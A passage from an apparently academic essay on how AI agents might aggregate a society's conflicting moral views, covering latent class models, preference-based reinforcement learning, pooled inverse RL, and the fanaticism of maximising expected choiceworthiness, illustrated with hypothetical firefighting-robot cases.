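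| Class | Share | €300 more tax | 20 more minutes | 100 more injuries | 5 more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financially driven | 14% | 2.56 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Want-it-alls | 65% | 0.97 | 0.33 | 1.92 | 1.41 |
| Efficient | 22% | 1.02 | 1.72 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The model can also give the probability that a person belongs to each class. Before a commuter answers anything, these probabilities equal the class shares. Suppose the commuter then supports a proposal that lowers tax and travel time but increases injuries and deaths. The fitted model, which also includes each class's general attitude to change, predicts that 92% of the financially driven would support it, along with 60% of the efficient and 3% of the want-it-alls. Multiplying these figures by the class shares and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives a 46% chance that the commuter is financially driven, a 47% chance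 that they are efficient and a 7% chance that they are a want-it-all. If the commuter also supports a proposal that lowers tax but makes everything else worse, the chance that they are financially driven rises to 95%.

It is doubtful that all three classes hold moral views. The experiment asked people whether they supported a proposal, not whether it was right, and the effects on taxes and commutes would fall partly on them. Martinho and colleagues treat the weights as moral because the trade-offs affect people's well-being, and they avoid matching the classes to named theories such as utilitarianism. But the financially driven class may just have wanted to pay less tax. If so, an agent that used these classes would treat self-interest as a moral view with a credence of 0.14.

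### Do the classes change what the agent does?

Martinho and colleagues imagined two AI systems that choose transport policies for a society. One uses a single average model fitted to everyone's answers, and the other adds up the three classes' scores, weighted by each class's share. The two systems ranked the 16 original proposals in the same order. Across 5,000 randomly generated pairs of proposals, they ranked 85 pairs (1.7%) differently. In the three of these pairs that the paper examines, the average model ranked a proposal that saved travel time higher, while the three-class model ranked a safer one higher.

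Martinho and colleagues see the 85 cases as a sign that moral uncertainty matters. But they were all close calls, in which the two proposals' scores differed by at most about 0.15 points, and there is a simple reason why they were so rare. Adding up the classes' weights in proportion to their shares produces a single set of weights again:

| Model | Tax | Time | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
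| Three classes, added up | 1.20 | 0.60 | 1.43 | 1.07 |
| Single average model | 0.98 | 0.52 | 1.11 | 0.79 |

The supplement to *Computer Says I Don’t Know* gives the average model's weights. They are all smaller, because disagreement between people counts as inconsistency when a model has only one class. But the proportions are nearly the same, and only the proportions affect which of two proposals wins.

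The classes are more useful for showing who disagrees. The proposal that lowers tax and travel time but increases injuries and deaths ranks fifth out of 16 for the efficient, seventh for the financially driven and thirteenth for the want-it-alls. It ranks tenth in both combined models, which hides the conflict. The classes would also matter if the agent used another rule, such as a majority vote, under which the want-it-alls would decide everything.

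### Clusters that come with a way of acting

Commuters can judge a transport proposal as a whole, but a firefighting robot has to choose a whole sequence of actions. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, group people by how they weigh several values and learn a *policy* for each group, meaning a rule for choosing an action in every situation. The algorithm works roughly as follows:

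1. People compare pairs of action sequences. They say which sequence better serves each value, and which they prefer overall.
2. The algorithm learns one reward function for each value, which everyone shares, and several sets of weights on the values.
3. It assigns each person to the set of weights that best predicts their overall preferences, adjusts the rewards and weights to fit the comparisons better, and repeats. Early on, it sometimes adds or removes groups at random to avoid getting stuck with a poor division.
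4. An agent practises in a simulated world and learns how to act under each group's weights. At regular intervals, a random selection of people compare sequences from this practice, and the algorithm updates the rewards, weights and groups.

The researchers tested the method on two simulated societies. In a firefighting world, 15 people had five different sets of weights between them for professionalism and saving lives at any risk. In a driving world, 28 people had 14 different sets of weights between them for reaching the destination, protecting pedestrians and avoiding bumpy roads. The researchers compared the full method with a version that skipped the new comparisons in step 4, and with an older algorithm to which they added a grouping step. They averaged the results over ten runs and measured accuracy on comparisons the algorithms had not seen.

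| | Firefighting | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Actual sets of weights | 5 | 14 |
| Groups found by the full method | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Accuracy of the full method | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| Accuracy without new comparisons | 91.5% | 77.1% |
| Accuracy of the older algorithm | 92.2% | 89.0% |

The version without new comparisons still predicted most of the firefighters' preferences, but its policies were useless. An agent that maximises a learned reward can reach situations the original comparisons did not cover, where the reward may be badly wrong. The full method's policies were much better. In the firefighting world, about 47% of its groups had a policy among the best possible, and the others came close.

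Different weights often lead to the same preferences, so the number of groups can overstate how much people disagree. In the firefighting world, the two most similar groups disagreed on only about 5% of comparisons. This overlap also helps explain how a handful of groups could predict 91% of the preferences of drivers with 14 different sets of weights.

The method needs far more answers than real people could give. With the paper's settings, each simulated firefighter would compare about 88,000 pairs of action sequences during training. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that real applications would need fewer questions.

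The method also produces a separate policy for each group rather than one for the whole society. Designers with only one robot could average the groups' weights in proportion to group size and train a policy on the result, because everyone shares the same reward functions and each group's weights add up to 1. This averaging gives every person an equal say by assumption, even if some people feel much more strongly than others.

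### Pooling everyone's behaviour

Researchers could skip the grouping and infer one reward function from everyone's behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, 2021) studies algorithms that do this by measuring how much of each feature people's behaviour produces, averaging these amounts over everyone, and looking for a policy that produces the same averages. If rewards are weighted sums of the features, the resulting policy earns about as much reward as picking a person at random each time and acting as they would.

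This works well if people basically agree. Noothigattu and colleagues assume that there is one underlying set of weights, *w*\*, and that each person's own weights differ from it only by random noise:

*w*ᵢ = *w*\* + noise

If the noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and there are *d* features, the policy's expected shortfall from the best possible policy is at most proportional to *d*σ. The paper also proves that, in the worst case, no algorithm can do better than imitating a random person, even with unlimited data.

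They cite Rawls's comparison of morality with grammar to defend the assumption. Fluent speakers know the rules of their language but make mistakes when they are tired or distracted, and perhaps people likewise share moral rules but apply them imperfectly. This is a reasonable account of one person's inconsistent answers to the same kidney case. It does not fit the blockaded country, because a deontologist who saves the patient there is not misapplying utilitarianism.

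Noothigattu and colleagues warn that if people's rewards diverge widely, the pooled policy may not be coherent. Suppose that in a fire, 60% of residents would always send the robot to the insulin and 40% would always send it to the patient. A robot that matches their average behaviour will save the insulin in 60% of identical fires and the patient in the other 40%, although every resident would treat identical fires alike. Some people might defend this as a fair lottery, but then the designers should choose a lottery openly rather than get one as a side effect of averaging.

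Developers who train a language model on many people's pooled ratings face a similar problem. The training objective turns conflicting judgements into a single behaviour, so it acts as a voting rule even if the developers never chose one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the objective as a hidden ballot box.

### People who are themselves divided

So far, each person has belonged to one group or held one set of weights. But residents can also be divided within themselves, and then the order in which the agent combines their views can matter. The earlier example of three people shows this, if they divide their credence between a utilitarian theory U and a deontological theory D:

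| Person | Credence in U | Credence in D | Theory they favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 | 0.4 | U |
| Ben | 0.6 | 0.4 | U |
| Carla | 0 | 1.0 | D |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.6 | |

The pooled credence favours D, but a vote among the three people favours U.

A weighted sum avoids this problem if everyone uses the same scores for each theory. In the hospital, U gave the insulin 1 and the patient 0, while D gave the insulin 0 and the patient 3. Ana and Ben each get a total of 0.6 for the insulin and 1.2 for the patient, and Carla gets 0 and 3. Their averages are 0.4 and 1.8. Pooling the credences first gives 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for the insulin and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for the patient, which are the same totals. In general, for *n* people with credences *c*ᵢ(*t*),

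(1/*n*) Σᵢ Σ*ₜ* *c*ᵢ(*t*) × *t*(*a*) = Σ*ₜ* [(1/*n*) Σᵢ *c*ᵢ(*t*)] × *t*(*a*)

The left side is the act's score for each person, averaged over people, and the right side is the act's score under the averaged credences. They are equal because the order of addition does not matter.

The equality can fail if the researchers rescale each person's totals before averaging them. Suppose each theory gives 1 to the act it prefers and 0 to the other. The pooled totals are then 0.4 for the insulin and 0.6 for the patient. But if the researchers first rescale each person's totals to run from 0 to 1, Ana and Ben each give the insulin 1 and the patient 0, and Carla does the opposite, so the insulin wins by 2 to 1.

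Both orders have merits when they give different answers. Pooling takes account of Ana and Ben's doubts, which a vote would ignore. But it gives Carla more influence because she is certain, and certainty may be a sign of dogmatism. Letting people settle their own views first gives each of them an equal vote on the final question. That is a good reason to prefer it for an agent meant to respect people's own judgements, provided that people can settle the question.

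Some people are conflicted in the sense that Flanigan and Si describe, and forcing them to back U would attribute to them a verdict they haven't reached. A latent class model can also hide such a conflict. A 60% chance of belonging to the utilitarian class could mean that the person is torn, or that the person is certain of their view but the researchers are unsure what it is. If a torn person answers enough questions, the model will usually assign a probability close to 100% to whichever class fits their answers slightly better.

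### How small groups disappear

Researchers have to choose how many classes to use, and a group without a class of its own may vanish into a larger one. Martinho and colleagues compared models with one to four classes using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for complexity:

BIC = *k* ln *N* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, *N* is the number of answers, and *L* is the probability of those answers under the model. Lower scores are better. The model with three classes scored 1,369.5 and the one with four scored 1,361.0, so at least four classes were preferable by this criterion. Martinho and colleagues kept three because they thought more would be hard to interpret, and because a fourth improved the fit by less than 4%. The agent's model therefore does not represent the fourth class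 of commuters separately.

Following the criterion strictly would not protect very small groups either. Each extra class adds six quantities, so with 1,584 answers the criterion accepts a new class only if it raises ln *L* by at least 22. If a new class raised the probability of each of its members' answers from 70% to 95%, it would add about 0.31 per answer, or 4.9 for a person who answered 16 questions. Four such people would add less than 20, so a view held by four of the 99 commuters would not get its own class. If researchers surveyed ten times as many people and found 40 who held the view, the threshold would rise only to about 29, and the group would easily exceed it. Researchers can therefore protect minorities by surveying more people, or by questioning extra members of small communities and correcting the shares afterwards.

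Martinho and colleagues defend a small number of classes by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are better. That is sensible for predicting answers, but it doesn't settle which moral views deserve consideration. A view held by only a few people may deserve it even if including that view barely improves the predictions.

The clustering method can also absorb small groups. If two clusters' weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues move the smaller cluster's members into the larger one. They then get the larger cluster's weights rather than a compromise between the two, at least until the next update.

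The effect of merging a small group into a larger class depends on how the agent combines the views. Under a weighted sum, the merger changes little if the larger class's weights shift to reflect its new members. It matters more under rules that apply each view separately, such as a unanimity rule, or that take the median score. Under a unanimity rule, a few absolutists who think the robot must never kill could block an act, but not if the summary has merged them with people who merely dislike killing.

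### Too few answers from each person

Some surveys cannot reveal a society's divisions no matter how many people take part. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) study what researchers can learn when each person makes only one or two comparisons. They assume each person scores options by a weighted sum of features, and give everyone's weights the same overall size so that no one's preferences count as stronger than anyone else's.

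Under these assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest average score, if enough people answer and the researchers can ask about any combination of features. But it doesn't show how much people disagree about that option. Suppose half of one town wants the robot to save younger people first and the other half wants it to save older people first, while nobody cares about nationality. In a second town, half want it to save citizens first and half foreigners, while nobody cares about age. If people choose at random when they don't care, every question splits both towns evenly, so a researcher with one answer per person could not tell which town is divided over age.

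Asking each person two questions can distinguish the two towns. In the first town, someone who saves the younger person in one question will do so again in the next, while in the second, a person's two answers about age will match only half the time. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of views, although estimating its finer details takes many more people. A single question about whether someone *strongly* prefers an option can also be enough.

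Even the average is harder to find if answers are noisy and people's preferences can differ in strength. In the earlier example of four residents, one chose *A* 95% of the time and the other three each chose *B* 70% of the time. The total of their scores favoured *A*. But if many such people each answered once, *A* would get only (0.95 + 3 × 0.30) ÷ 4 = 46% of the answers, so *B* would seem better. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, show that researchers can recover the ranking by average score if they repeat questions to the same person. The number of repeats they must allow for grows only slowly as the options' averages get closer. Existing data sets often have too few answers per person. One collection of AI model ratings they cite has 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

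*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous either-or answers show which option people favour on average, but not how much of their disagreement comes from stable differences between people. Researchers can measure that by asking each person the same question again, and can find out how many people had no clear preference by letting them abstain.

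## How a moral view with little support can decide every choice

After designers list the moral views and each view's share of support, the agent still needs a rule for choosing between acts. The best-known rule is maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC), which the robot used in the burning hospital. MEC weights each view's scores by its credence and adds them up, so a view with almost no credence can still decide the choice if its stakes are large enough.

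### The case for counting stakes

A simpler rule would be to follow whichever theory has the most credence. MacAskill and colleagues object that the result can depend on how finely someone divides the theories. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, which in this case requires killing one person to save ten, and 0.4 in a theory that forbids it. Under this rule, they should kill. They then realise that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions, which agree about this case, and give each a credence of 0.3. The theory that forbids killing now has the most credence, so they should not kill. An agent that followed the largest group in a society would have the same problem, because researchers decide how many classes to sort people into. Under MEC, the split makes no difference, because two theories with credences of 0.3 count for as much as one with 0.6.

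The person could instead choose the act that is most likely to be right. This avoids the problem of splitting but still ignores the stakes. Suppose act *A* is permissible under a theory with 0.51 credence but gravely wrong under one with 0.49, while act *B* is slightly wrong under the first theory and permissible under the second. *A* is more likely to be right, but choosing it seems reckless. *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) compares such choices to wearing a seatbelt. People wear seatbelts even though they probably won't crash. Someone who thinks that eating meat is probably fine, but that it may be severely wrong, has a similar reason to accept a slightly less tasty meal.

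MacAskill and colleagues' main argument is that people should treat moral doubt like doubt about facts. Sophie is sure that she should not eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience, which is a factual question, or about what makes something a person, which is a moral one. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, Sophie might have to find out which kind she had before she could decide what to eat, which MacAskill and colleagues find bizarre. Expected utility is the standard way to handle doubt about facts, so they conclude that MEC should be the standard way to handle moral doubt.

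It can make sense to assign probabilities to moral claims even if moral truths, unlike the weather, are not a matter of chance. The same holds in mathematics. The thousandth decimal digit of π either is 7 or isn't, yet someone who has not worked it out can sensibly pay up to ten cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, doubt the analogy because a gambler can measure every outcome in dollars, while two moral theories may have no unit in common. They also think someone torn between moral theories should look for the best compromise rather than the best gamble.

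The second point has more force for a society, since the argument about Sophie concerns one person's doubt. A society needs its own reason to count stakes, and one reason is that a majority vote ignores them. If 60% of residents think it slightly better for the robot to break down doors without warning, and 40% consider this a grave violation of the home, a majority vote sides with the 60%. Under MEC, the 40% can win because they see much more at stake.

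### A fire in which 1% decides

Szabo and colleagues show how this sensitivity can go too far. A firefighting robot reaches a smoke-filled hallway about five minutes before the human firefighters can. Through an open door on the right, it detects a collapsed person who will die unless it controls the flames. The room behind a closed door on the left has four listed residents, and there is a 50% chance that they are still inside. The robot has time for only one room.

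Going left saves two people on average and going right saves one, so the utilitarian theory favours the left room. The deontological theory includes a very strong duty to save a person in immediate danger, so it favours the right room. Almost everyone the robot acts for is a utilitarian, so utilitarianism gets a credence of 0.99 and deontology gets 0.01.

| Act | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Weighted total |
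|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −11.98 |

The robot goes right, as the 1% want, and would do so with even less support for deontology. The deontological scores differ by 9,000 and the utilitarian scores by 1, so the robot follows deontology if that theory's credence is above 1/9001, or about 0.011%. In a country of a million people, 112 convinced deontologists would be enough. In general, a theory whose stakes are *R* times its rival's determines the choice between two acts if its credence is above 1 ÷ (1 + *R*). In the burning hospital, *R* was 3 and the threshold was 25%. The threshold falls smoothly as *R* rises, so no obvious point separates reasonable attention to stakes from fanaticism.

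The robot's choice depends on the units of each theory's scores. If someone divided both deontological scores by 10,000, the totals would be −1.00 for the left room and −1.98 for the right, and the robot would go left. Szabo and colleagues assume that the theories' scores are already on a common scale, which rules out rescaling one theory alone. They add that extreme scores also occur outside this example. International law prohibits torture even when it is the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and utilitarians who count everyone who might live in the far future can also arrive at enormous numbers.

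People can sometimes estimate relative stakes by moral judgement. MacAskill and colleagues do this for the philosopher Peter Singer's view that failing to give to the very poor is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. When they wrote, saving a child's life through charity cost about $3,200. They think ordinary morality would require someone in a rich country to pay that much to save a drowning child, and even to prevent a one-in-ten chance of the child drowning. They are much less sure about a one-in-a-hundred chance. So they estimate that giving, if Singer is right, matters at least ten times as much as keeping the money does if he is wrong, but perhaps less than a hundred times. On these figures, a credence of 10% in Singer's view is enough to make giving the better choice, while a credence below 1% may not be. This rough estimate is far less extreme than a ratio of 9,000.

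Survey answers cannot supply such a ratio, because the scores that researchers fit to them partly measure how consistently a person answers. A resident whose answers are always consistent could get enormous scores, and an agent that added up those scores could be fanatical without anyone intending it.

### What counts as fanaticism

Philosophers had usually described fanaticism informally, as the domination of a decision by theories with little credence. Szabo and colleagues turn this into a definition in four steps:

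1. *Restricted framework.* Keep some of the theories, remove the others, and scale up the remaining credences so that they add up to 1 again.
2. *Dominant subset.* A group of theories is dominant if the rule ranks the acts the same way with that group alone as with all the theories, but ranks them differently with only the other theories.
3. *k-fanaticism.* Choose a number *k* between 0 and 0.5. A rule is *k*-fanatical if, whatever theories and acts one starts with, one can add new theories with a total credence of at most *k* that form a dominant subset.
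4. *Pascalian fanaticism.* A rule is Pascalian if it is *k*-fanatical for every such *k*, however small.

The last name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. In the robot's case, deontology is a dominant subset because MEC ranks the right room first whether it uses deontology alone or both theories, but ranks the left room first when it uses utilitarianism alone.

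The third step requires more than the existence of a dominant subset, because a theory with little credence can reasonably break a tie. Suppose utilitarianism gives the left room −1 and the right room −2, while a milder deontological theory does the reverse. If they have equal credence, their totals are equal. A third theory with a credence of 0.01 gives the left room −1 and the right room 0, so the right room is chosen. The third theory is a dominant subset only because the other two cancel out. If utilitarians outnumbered deontologists by 60 to 40, the totals would be about −1.40 for the left room and −1.58 for the right, and the left room would be chosen with or without the third theory. Under a fanatical rule, a small group with suitable scores could prevail however unevenly the other views were split.

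By this definition, "fanatical" is a severe charge, because it means that in every possible society some small group could dominate. A rule counts as "not fanatical" if there is even one possible society in which no small group could dominate. That is a rather weak assurance, since small groups might still dominate in many others.

### Two rules that are fanatical at any credence

Szabo and colleagues prove that MEC is Pascalian. Given any set of theories and at least two acts, they construct one new theory with credence *k* that takes over. It puts last year's loser, so to speak, on top: its favourite is an act other than the one that the existing theories jointly favour. It then spaces the acts evenly, so that the act in position *i*, counting from the bottom, gets a score of

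*i* × *m* ÷ *k*

MEC multiplies this by the credence *k*, which cancels the division and leaves *i* × *m*. Each step up the new theory's ranking therefore adds *m* points to an act's total, however small *k* is. If *m* is larger than any difference between the totals from the other theories, the final ranking follows the new theory.

In the robot example, utilitarianism alone gives totals of −1 for the left room and −2 for the right, so *m* = 5 is more than enough to outweigh the difference. If a new view with a credence of 0.01 scores the left room 500 and the right room 1,000, the totals become −0.99 + 5 = 4.01 and −1.98 + 10 = 8.02, and the robot goes right. With a credence of one in a million, the new view would need scores of 5 million and 10 million to add the same 5 and 10 to the totals.

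The second theorem concerns *maximin*, which ignores credences and chooses the act whose lowest score under any theory is highest. If a new theory gives every act a lower score than any existing theory does, its scores alone determine the choice. In the printed proof, the new theory ranks last an act that was already last, which need not change the ranking. The construction works if the new theory ranks the previous winner last instead. In the robot's case, a theory that scores the left room −4 and the right room −3 is enough to determine the choice.

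Under maximin, a theory can decide the choice by giving both rooms very low scores, even if it sees little difference between them. The new theory's two scores differ by only one point. A theory that gave the left room 1,000 and the right room 2,000 would have no effect on maximin, because the lowest scores would still be the utilitarian −1 and −2. Under MEC, the same theory would decide the choice with a credence of 0.01.

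The theorems show that a small group *could* dominate, not that such extreme views are common. But any resident who understood MEC would have a reason to exaggerate. If the deontologists can win by claiming that 9,000 times as much is at stake, the utilitarians can exaggerate too, and the agent will follow the group that claims the highest stakes.

### Earlier replies to the problem

Ross (2006) began the modern discussion with *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, which argued that people choosing a moral theory to act on should consider its stakes as well as its probability. If nothing matters morally, every option is equally good, so a person loses nothing by acting as if something does matter, however likely it is that nothing does. The same reasoning gives enormous influence to a theory under which almost everything is at stake.

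MacAskill and colleagues discuss two replies by Ross. The first is to accept the conclusion "however counterintuitive it may seem at first". The second is that nobody should have more than an infinitesimal credence in such an extreme theory, meaning a credence smaller than any positive real number. MacAskill and colleagues think this would be overconfident. Immanuel Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe, at least on some readings, believed that certain acts are wrong whatever the consequences, and new arguments could give anyone a reason to take that view more seriously. The second reply is not available to an agent that acts for a society, because the share of residents who hold a view sets the agent's credence in it. If one resident in a hundred holds a view, its credence is 0.01, even if philosophers think it should be lower.

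Accepting the conclusion causes another problem when the stakes are infinite. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% confident in utilitarianism but has a 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. Under MEC, the total for lying is minus infinity, so Doug should let the ten people die. But MacAskill and colleagues argue that he should also have some credence in a theory on which letting them die is infinitely wrong, and some in theories on which each option is infinitely right. The totals are then undefined, so MEC cannot rank his options.

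Their main reply is that doubt about facts raises the same problem for ordinary expected utility, since a person should not completely rule out an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers. They expect the best solution for factual doubt to work for moral doubt too.

MacAskill and colleagues add two replies that are specific to morality. The first is that an absolutist theory may only rank acts, without giving any of them an infinite score, and a voting rule can then combine it with other theories. The second is that the result depends on how the two theories' scales are matched. If saving a life is equally important in both theories, lying is infinitely important for the absolutist. But one could instead assume that a lie is equally important in both. Saving ten lives is then many times as important as a lie for the utilitarian, and infinitely less important than a lie for the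 absolutist. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that Doug divide his credence in utilitarianism between two versions, one for each assumption. On their numbers, he should lie to save the ten lives if his credence in the second version is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism.

Doug then acts sensibly, but a tiny credence still decides what he does. If he has 1% credence in absolutism, he needs only about 0.01% credence in the second version of utilitarianism to act this way. The first version has no effect on the result, even if nearly all his credence is in it.

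These two replies also don't help with the robot, whose deontological scores are large but finite. Makins stresses that infinite values make the calculation break down, whereas with very large finite values it still works but gives answers that seem wrong. That leaves only the main reply, which depends on what people should do about tiny chances of enormous outcomes.

### Is fanaticism always a mistake?

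Philosophers who study risk use "fanaticism" for a claim about outcomes rather than theories. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) defines it as the view that any good outcome, however good, is worse than some tiny chance of a vastly greater good, and any bad outcome is less bad than some tiny chance of an extreme disaster. In an example from Harris's *Summary* of a paper by Hayden Wilkinson, a donor can either spend £1,500 on mosquito nets that will probably save a life or support a project to simulate human brains, which is probably physically impossible but would let valuable life continue indefinitely if it worked. A fanatic would choose the project if its expected value were higher.

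This apparent mistake is hard to avoid. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of the value of risky prospects must have one of three unattractive features. A series of exchanges shows why. Someone certain to get one extra year of happy life could exchange it for a 99% chance of ten years, then exchange that for about a 98% chance of 100 years, and so on. Each exchange makes the possible gain ten times larger and the chance of getting it only 1% smaller. After 1,000 exchanges, the person has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of an unimaginably long life, and will almost certainly get nothing.

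Someone who accepts every exchange, and concludes that the last prospect is better than the first, is *reckless*. Someone who refuses one of them is *timid*, because they pass up a vastly larger gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only other option is to accept that each prospect is better than the one before but deny that the last is better than the first. This gives up *transitivity*, which requires that anything better than a second option must also be better than whatever that second option beats. Francis's *Summary* of the paper gives everyday examples of timidity and recklessness. It would be timid to run out of toilet paper because a car might kill you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a violent loan shark because your lottery ticket might win.

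Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. One of the costs he lists is that rankings can depend on remote events that the choice does not affect, including events in ancient Egypt. This happens, for instance, if one avoids recklessness by putting an upper limit on value. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, considers a function of this kind:

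U(*x*) = 100 × tanh(*x* ÷ 100)

For small amounts, U is almost equal to *x*, but it never exceeds 100. Suppose one option produces 10 units of good for certain and another offers an even chance of 21 units or nothing. If the world contains nothing else of value, the expected values of U are 9.97 and 10.35, so the gamble is better. If the world already contains 200 units, which could be the happiness of people who died thousands of years ago, the expected values are 97.05 and 97.01, so the certain option is better.

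MEC sometimes lets a tiny credence decide, but that alone is not enough reason to dismiss it, because anyone who wants to avoid this result must accept another strange one. Kaczmarek and colleagues also consider the question open, even though they count resistance to fanaticism as an advantage of their own theory.

### From unlikely outcomes to unpopular moral views

*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* extends the discussion to moral and other normative uncertainty. But the chain of exchanges is most persuasive when each prize is a larger amount of the same thing, such as years of life. When the exchanges move from one moral theory to another, the prizes are no longer the same kind of thing, and comparing them requires a common scale that may not exist.

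Baker argues that the usual ways of avoiding fanaticism work less well for unlikely moral views than for unlikely outcomes. If a mugger promises you an astronomical reward tomorrow for your wallet today, you can plausibly say that you know it is a lie and ignore the possibility. But nobody knows that every high-stakes moral theory is false. Any theory has an *amplified* version, which has the same account of what is right and why, but on which a million times as much is at stake. The two versions fit the same moral judgements and are equally simple, so philosophers have little except raw intuition to rule out the amplified one.

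An upper limit is also harder to justify. Someone may reasonably limit how much they care about their own gains, but a utilitarian who thinks every additional happy life matters as much as the last will reject any limit on moral value. One could instead leave the theories unchanged and apply a function such as U to their scores. Baker first shows that this can work. Suppose a moderate theory with a credence of 0.99999 gives two acts scores of 10 and 5, and a fanatical theory with the remaining credence gives them 5 and 1,000,000. MEC favours the second act by about 15 to 10, while the limited scores favour the first by about 10 to 5.

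The same limit can hide real differences in stakes. In another of Baker's examples, a theory with a credence of 0.49 scores act A at 100,000 and act B at 0, while a theory with a credence of 0.51 scores A at 0 and B at 10,000. A seems the better choice, because the first theory's stakes are ten times as large and its credence is almost as high. But the function turns both large scores into 100, so B wins by 51 to 49.

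In the robot example, the function sends the robot left, as the 99% want, because it turns the deontological scores for both rooms into almost exactly −100, so they hardly affect the choice. But the robot would still go left if all but one person in two million converted to deontology, so the limit would have replaced one kind of fanaticism with another. A higher limit would avoid this particular result, but to choose it, designers would need to know roughly how large each theory's scores would be.

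Baker adds that someone who doubts which moral theory is right should also doubt whether to use MEC or a cautious alternative. As the stakes grow, MEC gives the fanatical act an ever higher total, while the cautious rule's totals barely change. If the person then weighs the two *rules* by their stakes, MEC's larger totals decide between them, and the fanatical act wins again. Bentham's Bulldog (2025) defends a similar conclusion in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*. Baker thinks that one might stop the regress by holding that people should simply follow the correct decision theory, even if they do not know which one it is. That would not help designers much, because they have to choose a rule to install.

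Makins attributes the problem to using the values that moral theories themselves assign to options. He would instead ask how much the person would desire an option if they supposed the theory true. An agent that learns from surveys already does something similar, because it starts from residents' judgements. But desires in Makins's sense include self-interest, which an agent that learns ethical preferences should leave out. Some residents may also care so strongly about what they believe that one person's desires could still outweigh everyone else's.

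### A person's doubt and a convinced minority

The defence of fanaticism is about someone who does not know what will happen. A resident with a 1% credence in deontology is in a partly similar position. She thinks leaving the collapsed person might be a terrible wrong, and she may want the robot to go right for the same reason she wears a seatbelt. If every resident has this doubt and accepts MEC, the robot acts as each of them would.

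Even here, the comparison with ordinary risk has a limit, because the truth of a moral theory doesn't vary from one fire to the next. If each fire has an independent 1% chance of a ceiling collapsing, about ten ceilings will collapse in 1,000 fires, and precautions will help in those cases. The robot, however, would go right every time, and about 1,000 more people would die than if it had always gone left. If the deontological theory is false, that caution would not have been worthwhile in any of the fires. The resident can still defend her choice as a reasonable gamble, but not by saying that the gains and losses will even out.

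If 9,900 residents of a town are certain utilitarians and 100 are certain deontologists, the credence of 0.01 in deontology is the share of residents who hold that view, not anyone's chance of being mistaken, so the choice is not a gamble. The chain of exchanges is also less persuasive here, because a lower credence means that more actual people reject the act, whereas in the original version a smaller probability means only a slightly larger risk of getting nothing. It is much less obvious that losing the agreement of another hundred residents is worthwhile whenever the remaining supporters see ten times as much at stake.

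Szabo and colleagues object to fanaticism on democratic grounds. It lets one theory act as a dictator, or a few theories as an oligarchy. They also argue that a society is unlikely to trust an agent that can disregard almost everyone's views, but they offer no evidence for this. The objection to dictatorship doesn't need evidence about trust. The agent was meant to learn from residents so that nobody would impose a morality on everyone else, and MEC can let 100 people impose theirs on the other 9,900.

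The 100 could reply that small minorities are sometimes right, and that a majority can be complacent about a grave wrong. That is a good reason to listen to them and let them try to change people's minds. But it doesn't justify letting the stakes they claim decide the choice, because people can also sincerely believe the stakes are enormous when their view is hateful or mistaken. When everyone is convinced of their own view, we can't tell whether a group is right from how serious it thinks a matter is.

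An example from Kaczmarek and colleagues helps show the difference between protection and control. A donor can give to a charity that will save one child from malaria, or to one that reliably converts people to a religion and so, according to that religion, saves them from eternal damnation. The donor has almost no faith in the religion, but the stakes are so high that MEC might still favour the second charity. Now suppose that an AI agent distributes a country's aid budget and 1% of citizens belong to the religion. They have a strong claim to practise it, to spend their own money on converting others, and to refuse to take part in what they think is wrong. But MEC could give them the whole budget, to which they have no comparable claim.

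The same distinction applies in the burning building. If one of the four residents behind the left-hand door is a deontologist, she may give up her own chance of rescue for the person across the hall, but not her neighbours' chances.

This line is not always easy to draw. A person who believes that embryos or animals have full moral status wants them protected, so an exemption from taking part would not satisfy that person. Such views need some influence over what the agent does to others, or the agent will follow the majority whenever a minority's concern is for someone else. Designers who want stakes to count without deciding everything could rescale the theories' scores or discard the most extreme ones. Either way, they would have to choose how much influence to give a small group's conviction.

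## Rescaling moral views to give each a proportional say

In the smoke-filled hallway, deontology decided where the robot went despite having only 1% of the credence, because its scores differed by 9,000 points and the utilitarian scores differed by one. That result assumes that a point means the same thing in both theories. If it doesn't, designers can rescale each theory's scores before combining them, and deontology may lose its advantage.

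### Looking for an exchange rate

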